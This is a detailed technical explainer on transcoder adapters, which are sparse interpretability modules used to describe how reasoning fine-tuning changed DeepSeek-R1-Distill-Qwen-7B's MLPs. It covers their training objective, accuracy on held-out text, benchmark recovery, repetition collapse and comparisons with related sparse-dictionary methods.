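Each of the 28 layers can be either the target or the replacement, so there are 2^28 possible mixtures, about 268 million. The bridging losses cover only the mixtures that switch once between target and replacement layers. Gao and colleagues (2025) had proposed this shortcut for connecting ordinary transformers with versions whose weights are mostly zero. Hu and colleagues describe it as a first-order approximation of training on all the mixtures.

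The last term keeps the features sparse:

```
sparsity loss = Σ over layers and features of  a_i · ‖d_i‖
```

Here d_i is the feature's decoder direction. The penalty includes its length, ‖d_i‖, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder directions, without changing the adapter's output. For example, a feature with activation 1 and a direction of length 1 adds the same vector as one with activation 0.01 and a direction of length 100, but a penalty on activations alone would be 100 times smaller for the second. Multiplying each activation by ‖d_i‖ gives 1 in both cases. Without any sparsity penalty, hundreds or thousands of features could fire at once in each layer, which would make the adapter about as hard to read as the MLP.

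The adapter's penalty can't produce false chat-only features, as the L1 penalty in a crosscoder can, because an adapter has no base decoder to shrink. It can still make the adapter omit small but real changes. Hu and colleagues expect improvements from JumpReLU, which sets activations below a threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged, and from an extra loss to prevent features that never fire.

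### Why one cutoff per step is enough

Computing the bridging losses at all 28 layers would take 756 layer computations per training step, because a cutoff after layer k requires 28 − k further layers in each direction. The ordinary runs of the target and the replacement model take only 56. Instead of using all 28 cutoffs, Hu and colleagues draw one at random at each step, which adds 27 layer computations on average. This brings the total to about 83 per step rather than 812, before counting the backward pass that computes the gradients.

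One training step then looks like this:

```
1. Run the target on a sample. Keep its states h_1 … h_L and its predictions.
2. Run the replacement model on the same sample. Keep ĥ_1 … ĥ_L and ŷ.
3. Draw k at random from 1 … L.
4. Run ĥ_k through target layers k+1 … L.
5. Run h_k through replacement layers k+1 … L.
6. Add the output loss, both bridging losses, the hidden-state loss
   and λ times the sparsity loss.
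7. Update the adapters and nothing else.
```

Drawing one cutoff at random at each step works because all 28 are equally likely, so the expected bridging gradient is the average of their gradients. The noise from individual draws tends to cancel over many steps. Training takes about 50,000 steps, so each cutoff is drawn around 1,800 times.

At each training step, the replacement-to-target loss trains the adapters up to the cutoff layer k, and the target-to-replacement loss trains those above it. Every adapter therefore gets a training signal at every step, regardless of the cutoff.

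The paper's formulas sum the bridging losses over all layers, but a single draw with weight 1 estimates their average, which is 28 times smaller. Dividing the full sum by 28 keeps the same balance with the other losses. When k = 28, no layers remain, so the replacement-to-target loss repeats the output loss and the target-to-replacement loss is zero.

### Training without the bridging losses

Hu and colleagues trained one adapter without the bridging losses to see what those losses contribute. In the test, they swapped replacement layers into the target model for its first k layers, its last k layers or just one layer, then measured the KL divergence from the unmodified target.

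The adapter trained without bridging still had very low hidden-state error, but the KL divergence rose across the replacement tests, most of all when the *last* k layers were replacement layers. The bottom row of the invented example shows this arrangement, with a late layer still correcting an error that its input no longer contains. The real late adapters may have learned similar corrections, or they may just have done badly on states that did not occur in training.

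Some of this advantage comes from the training objective, because the bridging losses train for replacing the first or last k layers. The test with one replacement layer is more independent, because training never uses a single replacement layer with target layers everywhere else, unless it is the first or last layer.

The ablation measured hidden states and next-token predictions, not the quality of long answers. An adapter trained without bridging might write long answers just as well, because generating an answer uses all the replacement layers together, and errors that cancel between layers do no harm. The stronger reason for the bridging losses is interpretation, because they make the features in a layer more likely to describe what fine-tuning changed in *that* layer.

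### Models, data and settings

The base model is Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the target is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Hu and colleagues trained five sets of adapters, which differ only in the weight λ on the sparsity loss.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Adapters | 28, one per layer, with 8,192 features each |
| Training text | 50,000 samples, about 380 million tokens |
| Batch size | 1 sample, averaging about 7,500 tokens |
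| Optimiser | Adam with default settings |
| Learning rate | Linear rise to 0.0008 over the first 5% of training, then cosine decay |
| Number format | bfloat16 (16 bits) |
| Weight on each of the four reconstruction losses | 1 |
| Sparsity weight λ | 0.01, 0.003, 0.001, 0.0003 or 0.0001 |

The training text comes from OpenThoughts3, a curated collection of reasoning responses by QwQ-32B. About 71% of the samples concern mathematics, 21% code and 8% science. Another 5,000 samples are held out from training and used later as examples for interpreting the features.

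The adapters learn to match the target's predictions on text that neither the target nor its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, wrote. They are trained on one sixteenth as many samples as the target was in its fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues dropped every sample of 10,000 tokens or more. The target's answers on AIME 2025 average around 13,000 tokens, so much of that text lies at positions the adapters were never trained on.

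To estimate how much of the adapters' shortfall comes from the training data alone, Hu and colleagues trained a second kind of surrogate, which they call the MLP fine-tuning *skyline*. It starts from the hybrid model and trains the MLP weights directly to minimise KL divergence from the target, with no sparsity penalty. If the skyline also falls short of the target, the adapters' shortfall need not come from their sparse design. They tried four learning rates for the skyline, from 0.003 down to 0.0001, and the lowest worked best. A still lower rate might have worked better, in which case the skyline underestimates the best performance achievable with this data, and the adapters look slightly closer to that limit than they are.

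The names of the released models could mislead anyone reproducing the five sparsity levels. Hu, the paper's first author, released the trained models with both λ and L0 in their names, which pair the largest weight, 0.01, with the densest adapter and the smallest, 0.0001, with the sparsest. A stronger penalty should give fewer active features, so the names probably list the weights in reverse order. The middle model, with λ = 0.001 and L0 = 1.4, has the same label in either order, and it is the one that Hu and colleagues interpret in detail. The release also includes two sets of adapters for the larger QwQ-32B, so the method has at least been run at that scale.

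### Many weights, few active features

The adapters are sparse, but they are not small. According to Hugging Face's *Qwen2.5-Math-7B / config.json*, the base model has 28 layers, a hidden width of 3,584 and an MLP width of 18,944. The sizes follow from these numbers:

```
features:           28 × 8,192 = 229,376

adapter weights:    encoder and decoder    2 × 8,192 × 3,584 = 58,720,256
                    biases                 8,192 + 3,584     =     11,776
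                    all 28 layers                            ≈ 1.64 billion

base MLP weights:   3 × 3,584 × 18,944                       = 203,685,888
                    all 28 layers                            ≈ 5.70 billion
```

The factor of 3 appears because each gated MLP has three matrices. The adapters have about 29% as many weights as the MLPs they accompany, which is consistent with Hugging Face listing the released 7B replacement models at 9 billion parameters. These adapters have more than a fifth as many parameters as their base model, while the rank-one adapter of Ward and colleagues had less than 0.03% as many as its base model.

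The number of features at work on any one token is far smaller.

| L0 per layer | Active features per token, all layers | Share of all features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.001% |
| 0.4 | 11 | 0.005% |
| 1.4 | 39 | 0.017% |
| 4.3 | 120 | 0.052% |
| 10.3 | 288 | 0.126% |

At L0 = 1.4, 28 constant vectors and an average of about 39 active features account for everything the adapters add at each token, though a particular token may have many more active features or none. Despite this sparsity, the replacement model does more arithmetic per token than the target, because it runs the base MLP as well as the encoder, which has to compute all 8,192 values in each layer to find out which are positive.

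An adapter needs many features, even though few are active at once, because it has to approximate the difference between two gated MLPs. The exact difference is a gated MLP that contains the neurons of both, here 37,888 per layer. The adapter approximates it with 8,192 simpler units, only one or two of which are usually active. This could fail badly if fine-tuning had changed every neuron in an unrelated way, with effects on every token. But even the sparsest adapter gets most next-token predictions right, as the comparison with the hybrid on fixed text will show, so the changes that matter for prediction must be considerably simpler than the exact difference.

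### Full transcoders for the fine-tuned model

The alternative is to train a full transcoder on the fine-tuned model's MLPs and compare it with one for the base model. Such transcoders exist for a smaller reasoning model in the same family, in EleutherAI's *skip-transcoder-DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B-65k*. Judging by the name, they have about 65,000 features per layer, eight times as many as the 7B adapters.

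Like a crosscoder, a full transcoder has to use most of its capacity to represent what fine-tuning didn't change. It also needs many more active features. Hu and colleagues put the usual L0 for full reconstruction at 20 to 200, compared with 0.1 to 10 for their adapters.

Full transcoders also take a lot of compute to train. In *Efficient Transcoder Adaptation for Fine-Tuned Models*, Tan, Xue and colleagues (2026) propose starting from transcoders that already exist for the base model. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on about 24,000 medical examples, updating only the MLP weights. Then they took public transcoders for the original model, with 16,384 features in each of its 26 layers, and trained them further in two stages. The first stage uses the same medical examples. The second uses the ordinary transcoder loss, the squared distance from the fine-tuned MLP's output plus an L1 penalty, on a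 sample of more general training data.

Adapting the transcoders took 1 million tokens and 0.2 hours on an H100 GPU. Tan and colleagues estimate that training from scratch takes about 1 billion tokens and 210 hours, roughly 1,000 times as much of each. When they put the original transcoders into the fine-tuned model without adapting them, the model's top-1 accuracy was close to zero. After adaptation, top-1 error and KL divergence were comparable to or better than those of transcoders trained from scratch.

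The saving in computation is clear, but the comparison of quality is weak. The figures for training from scratch come from an 18-layer model that Anthropic researchers trained for another study, not from Gemma, so both the model and the data differ. The original transcoders' near-zero accuracy is also surprising, because the fine-tuning was light and raised the model's score on a diagnosis benchmark only from 50.79% to 52.27%. Errors may build up when all 26 MLPs are replaced at once, so the original transcoders might do badly even in the original Gemma. Testing them there would show how much of the failure is due to fine-tuning.

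Tan and colleagues argue theoretically that an adapted transcoder ends up equal to the fine-tuned MLP. Their argument relies on results for infinitely wide networks, which they acknowledge as a limitation. It also assumes that the MLP and the transcoder have the same ReLU architecture, whereas Gemma 2's MLPs are gated. The argument might explain why a good starting point helps, but it can't guarantee that the features of a real adapted transcoder match the fine-tuned model's computation.

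Tan and colleagues also use the two sets of transcoders to describe what fine-tuning did, and report that the fine-tuned model activates more medical features. In one case, the original model follows a false chain from fever through flu and pneumococcal infection to tuberculosis, while the fine-tuned model reaches HIV through opportunistic infections and immune deficiency. This comparison raises a harder problem, because only the adapted transcoders were trained on medical examples, and that training may well lead them to find more medical features in any model. Adapting the transcoders to the original Gemma on the same examples would show whether the medical features increase there too. The labels for correct and incorrect reasoning features also come from manual annotation of just ten examples.

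An adapter avoids this confusion because the base MLP stays in place, and each feature adds something the base MLP lacks. The medical fine-tune would be an unusually clean test for adapters because its attention never changed. The hybrid model would therefore be the base model itself, and perfect adapters would recover the entire fine-tune.

A full transcoder is better than an adapter for tracing a whole computation, including the parts that fine-tuning reused. An adapter feature can respond to something the base MLPs computed several layers earlier, but the adapter has no features that describe that earlier computation. A researcher could combine the two, using a full transcoder for the base MLP and an adapter for the change from fine-tuning.

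## Accuracy of transcoder adapters on held-out text

Transcoder adapters describe fine-tuning well only if the replacement model still matches the target model on text the adapters were not trained on. Such text can differ from the training data in several ways, and some of these differences make for a much harder test than others.

| Kind of held-out text | Use in the adapter study |
|---|---|
| Unseen samples of the training dataset | 5,000 samples, used to interpret features but not to report accuracy |
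| Text by a different model | 5 million tokens written by the target, used for the main accuracy test |
| New tasks | Four benchmarks, scored on final answers |
| Other kinds of text, such as fiction or dialogue | None |

Hu and colleagues trained the adapters on reasoning text generated by QwQ-32B. Their main test used reasoning text generated by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the target model. They don't report which prompts produced the test text, so we can't tell how closely the test problems resemble those in the training data.

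Text written by the target is a sensible choice for this test because of how KL divergence adds up. If the target samples from its unmodified distribution, then

```
KL between the models' distributions over whole responses
    = average, over responses by the target, of the sum of KL at every position
```

Text by QwQ-32B wouldn't have this property. Small errors add up over a long response. For example, an average KL divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 50 over 5,000 tokens. But a test on fixed text can't measure how the replacement model continues after its own mistakes.

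### Next-token predictions

The table shows how often each model's most probable token differs from the target's. The models in the last two columns start from the hybrid model, and the skyline is the hybrid model with its MLPs fine-tuned to match the target.

| Model | Top-1 disagreement | Share of hybrid-to-skyline gap closed | Share of hybrid's disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.2% | | |
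| Hybrid | 28.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Sparsest adapter (L0 = 0.1) | 13.6% | about 75% | about 52% |
| Densest adapter (L0 = 10) | 9.2% | about 97% | about 68% |
| MLP fine-tuning skyline | 8.5% | 100% | about 70% |

For the densest adapter, the calculations are (28.5 − 9.2) / (28.5 − 8.5) = 0.965 and (28.5 − 9.2) / 28.5 = 0.677. The 97% is relative to a model that had no sparsity constraint, so it shows that sparsity reduced accuracy only slightly. The 68% is relative to the target itself, and the remaining 32% is disagreement that neither the base MLPs nor the adapters account for. Reporting both figures avoids suggesting that the adapter captured nearly everything fine-tuning did to the MLPs, or that its design caused errors that ordinary MLP training, with far more adjustable weights, didn't remove either.

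The 97% also depends on how well the skyline was trained. If better training had lowered the skyline's disagreement to 6%, the densest adapter would have closed 86% of the gap and the sparsest 66%, even though the adapters and their figures in the last column would be unchanged.

The results look better when measured from the base model. The replacement models remove 65% to 77% of the base model's disagreement, but the hybrid removes 10.7 points of that without any adapter.

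Most of the adapters' own improvement requires very few active features. The sparsest set removes 14.9 points with about three active features per token across the whole model, plus one constant vector per layer, though some of that reduction may come from the constants. Using about a hundred times as many active features removes only another 4.4 points.

Top-1 disagreement measures whether the target and surrogate prefer different tokens, regardless of how much their probabilities differ. If the target gives two tokens probabilities of 51% and 49% and the surrogate gives them 49% and 51%, they disagree, although the KL divergence is only 0.0008. If the target instead gives 99% and 1% and the surrogate gives 60% and 40%, they agree, although the KL divergence is 0.46. Hu and colleagues also measured KL divergence and found the same pattern, so near-ties don't explain why the adapters beat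 the hybrid, though they may account for many of the remaining disagreements.

### What the skyline can and cannot bound

The skyline could in principle reach zero disagreement, because the target's own MLP weights would solve its training problem perfectly. The 8.5% therefore estimates what ordinary training achieves with this data, not the limit of the architecture. Hu and colleagues use it to bound the error they expect from the difference between the target's training data and that of the adapters.

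The adapters come within 0.7 points of the skyline, even though they were also trained to match hidden states and keep few features active. The skyline was trained only to match predictions, which is what this test measures. This small gap is good evidence that a sparse adapter can represent most of what ordinary MLP training learns from the same data.

The remaining 8.5% is harder to explain. Hu and colleagues point to the training data, which came from a different model and was smaller in amount. But the target supplied the correct next-token distribution at every position during training, so the difference in data affected which contexts the skyline was trained on, not the distributions it was trained to produce in them. The skyline may have needed text in the target's style, more text of any kind, or a better training procedure.

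Hu and colleagues could measure the skyline's disagreement on the 5,000 unused samples by QwQ-32B, which they already have. A figure well below 8.5% would suggest that the change of author matters, while a figure near 8.5% would point to the amount of text or the training procedure. They could also train another skyline on 50,000 responses by the target, though this would take more compute.

The adapters could also be less accurate late in long answers, since the training data contained no samples of 10,000 tokens or more. Hu and colleagues don't break the results down by position, and an average over all positions could hide such a drop in accuracy.

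### Hidden states and partial replacement

The adapters also bring the hidden states closer to the target's. At every sparsity level, their normalised squared error is well below that of the base and hybrid models, and denser adapters have slightly lower error than sparser ones.

Low hidden-state error does not guarantee that the outputs match, as the adapter trained without the bridging losses showed. Similarly, when Shabalin and Piotrowski gave their pruned MLPs a direct connection from the layer's input and a correction for each neuron, the reconstruction error fell but the KL divergence did not.

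Replacing only some of the layers tests whether each model's layers can work with states produced by the other's. With the L0 = 1.4 adapter, Hu and colleagues found that replacing the first k layers, the last k layers or a single layer always gave a lower KL divergence than replacing all 28. The divergence fell steadily as they kept more of the target's layers.

Replacing more layers makes the predictions worse, so errors do build up. But the paper concludes that internal errors don't accumulate beyond what the final output reflects, which means the complete replacement model doesn't contain large internal errors that cancel out by the last layer. It also concludes that each adapter layer seems to approximate its own target layer without relying on later layers to correct its errors.

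Smaller cancellations could still pass the test. In an invented two-layer model, the squared length of the final error stands in for KL divergence. The first replacement layer adds an error of (3, 0). The second adds (−1, 4), which cancels a third of the first layer's error but introduces a new error in the second coordinate.

| Layers replaced | Final error | Squared length |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 |
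| First | (3, 0) | 9 |
| Second | (−1, 4) | 17 |
| Both | (2, 4) | 20 |

Each partial replacement has a smaller error than the full one, as in the real experiment, even though the second layer partly corrects the first layer's error. The test is therefore good evidence against strong compensation between layers, but it can't rule out weaker compensation.

Hu and colleagues also checked whether the replacement model's hidden states match the target's in the directions that the features read. If a feature fired on 2% of inputs in the replacement model, for example, they found the 2% of inputs whose hidden states in the target pointed most strongly along the feature's encoder direction, and counted how many inputs were in both sets. They repeated this with the base model's hidden states, and the overlap was substantially higher with the target's. Because the method always selects the same share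 of inputs, it would miss an error that shifted a feature's input by the same amount everywhere. The higher overlap does show that the features respond to distinctions that the target's states preserve better than the base model's do.

### Text unlike the training data

The study does not show how well the replacement model performs on novels, news articles or casual conversation. Sparse dictionaries often do worse on text unlike their training data, but how much worse depends on the dictionary.

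Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, measured this for a public Llama-3.1-8B SAE and for one they trained on Qwen2.5-7B activations from educational web pages. For each specialised domain, they then trained 1,024 extra features on the original SAE's reconstruction error. The table gives the explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average.

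| Text | Qwen SAE | With extra features | Llama SAE | With extra features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web text | 0.719 | | 0.672 | |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 0.657 | 0.713 |
| United Nations debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.756 |

The Qwen SAE reconstructed Russian text much less accurately than general web text, while the Llama SAE did almost as well on Russian as on web text. Neither did much worse on United Nations debates. The Qwen SAE's errors on Russian also hurt the model's predictions. When Koriagin and colleagues put its reconstructions back into the model, cross-entropy (the average negative log-probability of the correct next token) was 4.716. Adding the extra features lowered it to 2.060, with only about five more features active per token.

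Further training of the whole Qwen SAE on the debates raised its explained variance there to 0.850 but lowered it to 0.515 on general text. Transcoder adapters may also be less accurate on general text, because their training text consists entirely of reasoning about mathematics, code and science.

However, an adapter has an advantage over a full dictionary on unfamiliar text. An SAE loses part of the model's activation when it lacks the right features. An adapter leaves the base MLP in place, so if none of its features fire, the model becomes the hybrid plus 28 constant vectors. Its accuracy on prose might be close to the hybrid's. It could also be lower, because features may fire in the wrong places and the constants were fitted to reasoning text. Koriagin and colleagues gave their extra features no decoder bias, so that they add nothing unless a feature fires.

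Training on a matching domain can also help with medical text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on medical questions and answers for two Gemma 2 models. These explained roughly 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs trained on broad text, at similar sparsity. About 94% of the medical examples came from one collection of exam questions, and all had the same layout, so some of the improvement may come from learning the format rather than medicine.

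The choice of text can matter more than the choice of model. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024) reports that SAEs trained on a base model's activations on chats reconstructed a chat model's refusal direction better than SAEs trained on the chat model's own activations on the Pile, a large general text collection. A mismatch can also be repaired with little further training. In their work on SAE transfer, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues report that training on 5 million more activations, from chats, made a base-model SAE for Mistral-7B competitive with a chat SAE trained on 800 million tokens.

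The adapters were trained on another model's writing, and there is some evidence on the effect of doing this. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of SAEs from different random starting points and counted the features in each that had a close match in the other. For Pythia 2.8B, 29% of features had a match when the training text came from the model itself, compared with 23% when it came from the smaller Pythia 1.4B. For Pythia 1.4B, the figures were 71% for its own text and 69% for the larger model's. But in most of the other models tested, ordinary web text produced more matches than the model's own text, possibly because it is more varied. These figures measure how reproducible the features are, not how accurate they are. They suggest that training adapters on the target model's own text might give somewhat more stable features, but wouldn't guarantee it.

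These results all come from SAEs, and the evidence on how transcoders handle unfamiliar text is less direct. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobian of each MLP in Gemma 3 4B with that of its transcoder, to see whether the two respond similarly to small changes in their input. Most of the agreement came from transcoder features that closely match a single neuron, and the other features agreed much less. In late layers, keeping only the MLP's most active neurons matched its Jacobian as well as or better than the full transcoder did.

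A transcoder can match an MLP's output on some inputs without computing the same function, so it may be less accurate on new text. If an MLP computes 3m and a transcoder always outputs 6, they agree at m = 2 but differ by 3 at m = 3. Unfamiliar text is likely to contain more inputs where the two disagree. Adapters may behave differently because they approximate a smaller function and are trained through the whole model, but Hu and colleagues didn't compare Jacobians.

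A direct test would run the base, hybrid, replacement and target models on ordinary prose and on conversations. The base and hybrid models are essential because fine-tuning on reasoning may have barely changed predictions on a novel, in which case even a useless adapter would have low disagreement with the target model.

### Other model pairs and replications

The published results cover only one pair of models, whose target model was trained by distillation. They don't measure how well adapters work after reinforcement learning, ordinary chat tuning or narrow fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment. Hu and colleagues suggest using adapters to study chat tuning and emergent misalignment in future work.

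As of October 2026, no independent replication of the accuracy results is known. Tan and colleagues worked on a related problem but used full transcoders. The closest thing to an extension is Hu's own pair of adapter sets for QwQ-32B. One of them, posted under the username nathu0 as *transcoder-adapters-QwQ-32B-l1w0.0003*, has no model card, so its accuracy is unreported.

QwQ-32B would be an informative second target because it generated the text used to train the 7B adapters. If Hu trained adapters for QwQ-32B on the same dataset, the training text would come from the target model itself. Comparing their error with that of a matching skyline would help show how much of the 7B models' remaining disagreement came from training on another model's text, although QwQ-32B's larger size and different fine-tuning would also affect the result.

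## How much reasoning behaviour transcoder adapters restore

When the replacement model solves a problem by itself, it has to continue from its own output, including its mistakes. Hu and colleagues found that the replacement model's answers were about as long as the target's and that it typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy gained through reasoning fine-tuning. The hybrid model, which has the target's attention but no adapters, showed little sign of reasoning.

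### Why small errors matter more in long answers

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives a simple calculation. Suppose each step is correct with probability p, regardless of earlier steps, and a single wrong step ruins the task. The chance s of completing H steps is then

```
s = p^H      so      H = ln s / ln p
```

The table treats each token as a step and uses the approximate lengths of the target's answers on two mathematics benchmarks.

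| Chance of a fatal error per token | 4,000 tokens without one (MATH500) | 13,000 tokens without one (AIME25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.0002% |
| 0.01% | 67% | 27% |
| 0.001% | 96% | 88% |

The assumptions are too pessimistic for real models, whose accuracy varies from step to step and which can correct their mistakes, as the same paper points out. If every disagreement with the target were fatal, the densest adapter, with 9.2% disagreement, would have less than a 1% chance of getting through 50 tokens without a fatal error. It solves problems that take thousands of tokens, so nearly all of its disagreements must be harmless or repairable.

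It is hard to tell from the disagreement rate alone how many disagreements matter. *R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. On text written by the larger model, the smaller one predicted a different token 10.8% of the time. A third model classified fewer than half of these differences as changing the reasoning, and the rest as variations such as "let us" for "let's". Yet the smaller model solved only 12% of AIME problems, while the larger one solved 57%. Accuracy rose to 55% when a small classifier assigned about 12% of the tokens to the larger model and left the rest to the smaller one.

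Those accuracies were measured with the models always choosing the most probable token, which makes reasoning models prone to endless repetition. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, found that the same 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its AIME answers at low temperature. Loops, rather than bad mathematics, probably explain some of its poor score. The comparison still shows that a model can lose most of its accuracy with about 10% disagreement, so the adapters had to be tested on whole answers.

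### Benchmark results

Hu and colleagues used three mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark.

| Benchmark | Questions | Answers sampled per question |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 500 | 1 |
| AMC23 (2023 American Mathematics Competitions) | 40 | 10 |
| AIME25 (2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination) | 30 | 10 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 3 |

The target, the replacement models and the hybrid answered at a temperature of 0.7, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The base model answered at temperature 0, with a few worked examples in its prompt. Temperature divides the token scores before they become probabilities, so the top tokens are more likely at 0.7 than at 1. At 0, a model always picks the top token.

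Response lengths were close to the target's and varied between benchmarks in the same way, from around 13,000 tokens on AIME25 to 4,000 on MATH500. Matching this variation is better evidence than matching the average alone, because a surrogate that always wrote long responses would write too much on the easier problems.

Denser adapters were slightly more accurate. The paper plots the accuracies, and its text gives only one exact figure for a complete set of adapters: 26% on AIME25 at L0 = 1.4, 21 points above the hybrid. That figure is imprecise because AIME25 has only 30 questions. Its standard error is about 2.5 points if all the questions are equally hard for the model, but about 8 points if the model always solves some and never solves the others. Comparing models on the same questions reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it.

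The 50% to 90% range is measured from the base model, so it includes any gain from the target's attention alone. The hybrid was moderately more accurate than the base model on some of the mathematics benchmarks, so the adapters account for less of the gain on those.

The difference in prompting could also affect the range. Worked examples halved the hybrid's average accuracy. If they also hurt the base model, the true gain from fine-tuning and the share recovered are both smaller than they appear. The range resembles the 73% to 90% that Ward and colleagues' rank-one adapter recovered, but their target was a much lighter fine-tune of a larger model.

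### What the target's attention does by itself

Hu and colleagues tried to improve the hybrid's reasoning without adapters, because the adapters would have little to explain if it already reasoned well. Its poor results might have come from the prompt, or from a mismatch between parts that had never been trained together. They therefore tested prompts with worked examples at two temperatures, and separately retrained the normalisation weights on 1 million tokens.

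| Hybrid model | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, temperature 0.7 | 5.0% | 35.5% | 56.0% | 21.2% | 1,237 tokens |
| Worked examples, temperature 0 | 0.0% | 7.5% | 32.2% | 19.2% | 387 |
| Worked examples, temperature 0.7 | 0.0% | 12.5% | 29.4% | 23.1% | 382 |
| Retrained normalisation | 6.7% | 34.5% | 53.8% | 24.6% | 1,239 |

None of these attempts helped much. Even without examples, the hybrid averaged 1,677 tokens on AIME25, about an eighth as many as the target. Its score on GPQA Diamond was below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The target's attention and embeddings therefore don't produce long, successful reasoning when combined with the base MLPs.

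The MLP changes may not work without the attention changes. Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, tried swaps in the other direction, moving parts of DeepSeek's distilled models into the Qwen2.5-Math models they came from. The base model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 6.7% of the AIME 2024 problems. With the distilled model's MLPs, it solved none and wrote nonsense. The same swap also did serious damage at 7 billion parameters. Since changed attention also fails without changed MLPs, the two sets of changes seem to depend on each other, although a failed swap may only mean that the parts don't fit together.

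One of Shao and Wu's results seems to contradict the hybrid result. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, replacing only the matrix that produces each attention block's output raised accuracy from 6.7% to 20.0%, close to the distilled model's 23.3%. But these percentages represent two, six and seven problems out of 30. At 7 billion parameters, the same replacement made answers longer without notably improving accuracy, which agrees better with Hu and colleagues' result. Shao and Wu suspected mismatched normalisation, but moving the normalisation weights across as well didn't help, and retraining them didn't help the hybrid either.

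Attention can account for much of the gain from a reasoning fine-tune when the MLPs are frozen. Shao and Wu trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct this way on 1,000 reasoning examples, updating the attention output matrices, normalisation weights, embeddings and final token-scoring matrix. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 16.7% to 36.7%, the same as with all weights trained. The partial training achieved 77% of the full gain on MATH500 and 33% on GPQA Diamond. The hybrid result therefore describes how much attention and the MLPs each contributed in DeepSeek's fine-tune. The MLPs could contribute less in a different fine-tune, leaving adapters with much less to recover.

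The largest gap in the adapter results, as an explanation of the target, is that they don't account for changes in attention. The replacement model uses the target's attention, including whatever fine-tuning changed about which earlier tokens each position reads and what it copies from them. The 21-point gain on AIME25 comes from that attention and the adapters together, and no experiment separates their contributions. Running the adapters with the *base* model's attention would be a start, though they would probably need retraining for a fair test. Hu and colleagues point to recent sparse methods for decomposing attention, but consider it an open problem to compare two models with them.

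### Answers that collapse into repetition

Some responses degenerated into repeating the same few words. Hu and colleagues detected this with a window of 200 tokens that slides along the response. For every sequence of one to five tokens, they calculated how much of the window it filled:

```
coverage = (number of occurrences × length of the sequence) / 200
```

If any sequence covered more than 25% of a window, they cut the response off at the start of the earliest such window. A two-token phrase, for instance, had to occur at least 26 times in a window to pass this threshold. The table gives the percentage of responses cut off.

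| Model | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Fine-tuned MLPs (skyline) | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Dense transcoder | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Adapter, L0 = 10.3 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Adapter, L0 = 4.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Adapter, L0 = 1.4 | 17.7 | 9.2 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 8.3 |
| Adapter, L0 = 0.4 | 27.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 12.1 |
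| Adapter, L0 = 0.1 | 26.7 | 11.5 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 12.0 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 31.0 | 21.8 | 29.3 | 31.6 |

The averages understate how often the adapters collapse on long, hard questions. On AIME25, the two sparsest adapters collapsed in more than a quarter of their answers, compared with 5% or fewer on MATH500.

Pipis and colleagues offer an explanation for such loops. Suppose the target takes a useful next step 70% of the time and restates something the other 30%. A surrogate that can't distinguish the useful step from four plausible alternatives will split the 70% evenly among the five, giving each 14%, so restating becomes the most probable choice at 30%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 raises the probability of restating to 37% in the surrogate but lowers it to 23% in the target. Repetition also tends to reinforce itself, because models assign a phrase a higher probability each time they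 repeat it. A very sparse adapter could plausibly make this kind of error, since it may lack the features needed to pick the right step, but nobody has checked whether its loops start this way.

Hu and colleagues measured responses only up to the point where they were cut off, which has a large effect on the reported lengths. If the 26.7% of AIME25 answers that collapsed in the sparsest adapter had continued to the limit of 32,768 tokens, they alone would have added about 8,700 tokens to the average. The match in response length therefore depends partly on the rule for stopping loops. The rule also misses loops that repeat a long passage. If a model kept repeating a 100-token paragraph, most five-token sequences would each occur only twice in the window and cover 5% of it. Such a response would run to the limit and inflate the average. Pipis and colleagues looked for a 30-token sequence that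 occurs at least 20 times anywhere in a response, a test that would catch this kind of loop.

The effect on accuracy is probably smaller. Hu and colleagues still looked for an answer in the text before the cut, so a model could get credit for one it had already given. Accuracy varied much less between adapters than the rate of collapse did, which surprised them. They suggest that responses collapse mostly on questions neither model would have answered correctly.

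If every response cut off was wrong, and the model would otherwise have solved those questions as often as the others, the L0 = 1.4 adapter's accuracy on AIME25 without the collapse would have been 26% / (1 − 0.177), or about 32%. The collapse probably lowered accuracy by less than these six points, because loops are more common on hard questions. At temperature 0, Pipis and colleagues found loops in 51% of one small model's answers to the hardest AIME problems, but in only 13% of its answers to the easiest. Models can still solve some hard questions, and Hu and colleagues sampled ten answers per question on AIME25, so they could check how often the target solved the questions on which each adapter collapsed.

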